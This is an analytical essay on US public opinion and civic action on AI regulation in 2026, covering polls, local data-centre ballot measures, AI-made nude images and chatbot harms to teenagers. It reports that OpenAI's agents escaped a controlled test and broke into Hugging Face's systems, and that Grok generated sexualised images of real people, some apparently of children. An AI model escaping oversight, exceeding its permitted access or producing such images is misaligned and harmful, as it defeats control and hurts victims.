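Members of Congress are more likely to create an AI regulator if they think voters want one. Pollsters asked Americans many times in 2026 whether they wanted one. In November, residents of several dozen towns also voted on whether to restrict the large data centres that AI companies use to train and run their models.

### What Americans tell pollsters

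Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey from 1 to 5 October in which 66 per cent wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less. Support for more regulation was up six points since December, when the pollster interviewed 1,000 registered voters (Navigator Research, *Navigator Update 12.18.2025*, 2026). With samples of that size, the margin of error on the change is about four points, so the rise is probably real.

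Navigator also asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and the industry were chosen by 48 per cent, a new federal agency like the FDA by 33 per cent, and AI companies by 21 per cent. In a Gallup survey a year earlier, cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), 72 per cent said independent experts should run safety tests on AI products. Much of the public wants more expert oversight, though the appealing phrase "independent experts" may have raised support, and Navigator didn't ask who should choose them.

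Support depends a good deal on the proposal. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked about making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The poll surveyed 1,202 people, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. Two other September polls asked about slowing or pausing AI itself. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) covers the one for Politico.

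| Proposal | For | Against | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% | 9% | Quinnipiac, 1,202 adults |
| Slow AI development | 55% | 13% | Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults |
| Pause AI development to reduce risks | 48% | 31% | Politico, 2,064 adults |

In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options on the pace of AI development, 47 per cent of respondents chose slowing down, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

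Wording also affects how frightened people seem. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But in an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, only 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of extinction. In the same poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems.

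AI still ranks well below the cost of living among public concerns. In July, 45 per cent of voters chose the cost of living as one of the country's two biggest issues, and 4 per cent chose AI (Puck, 2026). In Navigator's October survey, 21 per cent put AI among five priorities for the president and Congress, compared with 61 per cent for inflation and the cost of living.

The November exit polls seem to contradict this. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23 per cent of voters told NBC News that data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. But a voter can call several issues major, whereas Puck's respondents had to choose two. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial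 issue. Many people blame data centres for their electricity bills, so some of these voters were probably thinking about living costs too.

Few people could judge a frontier model themselves. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 5,154 adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and scored 48 per cent on average, roughly what they would get by guessing. This low score is a good reason not to let voters set technical standards, but people don't need to know how a model works to want someone other than its maker to test it.

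### Local limits on data centres

The campaign against data centres began with complaints about particular buildings and bills. In November 2025 voters in Georgia removed two members of the commission that regulates electricity prices, after the main power company's bills had risen six times in two years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms* (2025), analysts blamed higher bills on demand from data centres, but also on the cost of modernising the grid and protecting it from extreme weather. A higher bill is therefore much harder to trace to data centres than noise from one next door.

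In 2025 a company proposed a $900 million data centre in Upper Sandusky, a small town in Ohio. Residents filled public meetings and questioned officials until the company withdrew its zoning request. They then worked with lawyers from Conserve Ohio on a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes use on average. The organisers needed 212 valid signatures and handed in 301, but officials accepted only 192. With hours left, residents collected 50 more, and officials accepted 37 of them, which was enough. More than 76 per cent of voters approved the ban, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

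On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts for the day range from just under 40 to 47, partly because people disagree about what to include; the 41, for example, include a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. Over the whole year, voters favoured limits in 46 of 47 decided measures, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

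Many of these measures are more limited than headlines about "bans" suggest. Some apply only to data centres above 25 megawatts, and one in Maine lasts 180 days. These are incremental measures that towns can revise once they know more. Others are harder to revise. One Kansas measure bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

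Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports a campaign group's estimate that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The industry still lost, although Stigler's theory suggests that such an industry should usually win. Its opponents won because they also had a lot at stake and lived close enough together to organise. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count 265,967 votes on 47 measures, or about 5,700 per measure. With that few voters, a few dozen volunteers can reach most of them.

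Politicians had begun to respond before the election. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development" but announced a pause on new data-centre permits as opposition grew. The group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state had to shut down an automatic permit system. Abbott lost to a Democrat who wanted a stricter moratorium.

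The election result is weaker evidence than it seems that data centres swayed votes. In a national survey of 1,000 adults in August, 48 per cent of people who opposed local data centres planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race, and 25 per cent for the Republican. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that the link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and background. But CBS News (2026) describes the election as mainly a verdict on Trump, with the economy also prominent. Voters who disliked his policies may have disliked data centres for the same reasons.

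Nobody has yet measured whether towns' limits on data centres reduce bills, water use or noise. State law often protects projects that already have approval, so some towns will get data centres they voted against. A company refused by one town may build in the next. Researchers could compare towns that adopted limits with similar towns that didn't, as they compared fenced and unfenced highway in Banff. They would also need to track where the refused projects went.

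The costs fall on developers and on towns that give up tax revenue. Owners of existing data centres may gain. The National Law Review points out that they will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. AI companies that already have enough computing power could therefore benefit from a campaign against their industry.

Few opponents of data centres are trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. In the August survey, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned environmental harm and 13 per cent mentioned distrust of AI or the industry. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in a few months, to 61 per cent, while broader views of AI stayed the same.

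These limits might still slow frontier AI as a side effect, much as the campaign against smog helped to remove lead from petrol because catalytic converters needed unleaded fuel. But that need applied to every American car with a converter, while a company can train a model in a town that welcomes data centres and use it anywhere. Town votes would change what companies can train only if they made computing scarce across the country, and probably abroad.

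### Sexual images made with AI

Anyone can use AI software to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. In October 2023 a classmate did this to Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and spread the pictures on Snapchat. Her family tried for about nine months to get them taken down and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened.

Berry and other teenage victims campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which Cruz wrote with Senator Amy Klobuchar. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

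By then a larger scandal had shown the limits of waiting for victims to complain. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, European regulators opened investigations, and X restricted the feature within weeks.

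The European Union then banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, in an amendment to its AI Act that applies from 2 December 2026. The Act covers those who supply and use AI systems, so regulators can act against the maker of the software without waiting for a victim to find the picture.

These images easily meet the first five of the six conditions for a public-driven fix. Victims can see the harm and often know which program caused it. Parents, women's groups and children's charities were already organised. Companies can block most of the requests at modest cost, and hardly any politician wants to defend the product. Victims and their supporters did much more than AI specialists to bring about the American and European laws, although researchers estimated the scale of the Grok scandal.

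The case is weak on the sixth condition, measurement. The EU ban is too new to have a measurable effect. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material online, identified 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. If that number later falls, the bans might have worked, or offenders might have moved to places the charity can't search. Some offenders also run openly released models on their own computers, where no company can block a request.

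### Chatbots and children

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. Parents testified before a Senate subcommittee the next month, and in October California passed SB 243, one of the first American laws on companion chatbots.

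Since January 2026, the law has required operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue. Some children's groups had withdrawn their support for the bill because they thought late amendments had weakened it. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, because he said it might amount to a total ban.

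Companies had made larger changes before the law took effect. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November. The lawsuits probably influenced these changes more than the new law did. In May 2025 a federal judge had let Garcia's case against Character.AI go ahead, so the company faced a possible trial, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with her and other families.

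The cause of harm is harder to establish with chatbots than with fake images. Lawyers can read what the chatbot wrote, which is more evidence than they have in most cases of this kind. But suicide usually has several causes, and a transcript can't show what a teenager would have done without the chatbot.

The best figures on the problem come from a company the rules are meant to control. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also reported that an updated model responded as it should in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77 per cent. OpenAI wrote and scored the test itself, so the result is more like Ethyl's research on lead than Parks Canada's collision records.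 From July 2027 operators must report to California how often they refer users to crisis services, but those reports won't show how many users the referrals helped.

### The Hugging Face breach and the warnings that followed

Victims of fake nudes and harmful conversations can speak out and warn the public, but the loss of human control over an advanced AI system might come with no such warning, or with one too late to act on. The closest thing to a focusing event for this risk came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

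Unlike the disasters that Birkland studied, the breach wasn't immediately obvious to everyone. The Straits Times reports that neither company knew about it at first, and the public learned of it only because the companies disclosed it. The breach was also hard to picture. Nobody died, and readers needed some technical knowledge to see why it mattered that software had attacked a company without being told to.

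Navigator's surveys suggest that concern grew mainly after experts explained the danger. The share of respondents putting AI among the top five priorities was 7 per cent in December 2025, 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned over the possibility of AI wiping out humanity, and another, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that the industry should pace its development. By 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed news of companies calling for a slowdown. The polls can't separate the effect of these warnings from that of an election campaign in which data centres were a major issue.

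People's general view of AI hardly changed. In March, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, 2026). In September, after the breach and the warnings, 53 per cent said so. Navigator found that 46 per cent viewed AI favourably in early October, up from 42 per cent a month before (Navigator Research, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling*, 2026). The breach and the warnings seem to have made the issue more urgent for people who were already worried, without persuading many others.

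AI company employees also sought public action in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Although they are experts, by writing publicly they were using public pressure rather than expert rule. Their letter could help turn alarm into policy, as organised scientists did for earthquake safety.

Goldman's test of interests gives the employees' warning more weight than a company's reassurance, because many employees own shares in their employers and would lose money if regulation hurt the business. The warning could also be self-serving, since a slower pace could protect leading companies from newcomers, but that seems a better reason to suspect the chief executives than to suspect engineers who risk their careers by speaking up. Outsiders can't check claims about models that only the employees have seen, so a letter is better grounds for an investigation than for deciding what the rules should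 be.

The federal response so far has been mostly voluntary. The White House accord creates no legal duties, and the Super Intelligence Force began by commissioning a report. The refinery deaths of 1924 likewise led to an expert committee but little control over leaded exhaust.

Voters have since changed who runs Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. The reworked FRONTIER Act would also expand incident reporting. Regular reports would help with the first and last of the six conditions, because people could learn of near misses and count them.

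The public would still lack a remedy and someone to pay for it. Drivers in Banff could ask for a fence, and engineers knew how to build one. People who worry about losing control of AI have asked for audits, a pause, a licensing agency and a ban, and specialists disagree about which of these would work. Any serious limit would also fall on a few very rich companies, and Wilson expected a scattered public to need a skilled advocate in that situation. In Navigator's October survey, 44 per cent of people trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, so neither party has yet become that advocate for most voters.

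### What governments did with public comments

Citizens can try to influence AI policy between elections by responding to official consultations. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines three. The American consultation was about whether companies should release the weights of powerful models, the numbers that let anyone run or modify them. Colombia's was about a national plan for adopting AI, and Australia's was about responsible AI in general.

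| Country | Open for comment | Comments | Comments per million people | What the government did with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 326 | About 1 | Said that it had listened, but did not show how the comments affected its report |
| Colombia | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 73 | About 1.4 | Published the final plan six days later, with the same structure and content |
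| Australia | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 510 | About 19 | Published a response linking concerns to actions, and set up a temporary expert group |

Turnout was low for ordinary reasons. Colombia gave people just over a week to respond and didn't attach the draft plan to its call for comments. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and did little to publicise them beyond speeches in Washington and an official notice. Individuals sent about three-quarters of the American comments, but Aaronson and Moreno think most came from people with a stake in the issue. In Colombia, 57.5 per cent of the respondents were academics.

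Australia did better on both counts. It held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. People may have been keener to take part because of a recent scandal over an automated system that had unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which set up the expert group partly because respondents had asked for specialist oversight. But the group was temporary, and the government still had to decide whether to follow its advice.

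Americans cast about 800 times as many votes on local data-centre measures as they sent comments on model weights. The comparison is not quite fair, because people already at the polls for other reasons could vote easily. The ballot measures were also easier to answer and had legal force. In OECD countries, only 32 per cent of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation, so many may have decided that commenting wasn't worth the time.
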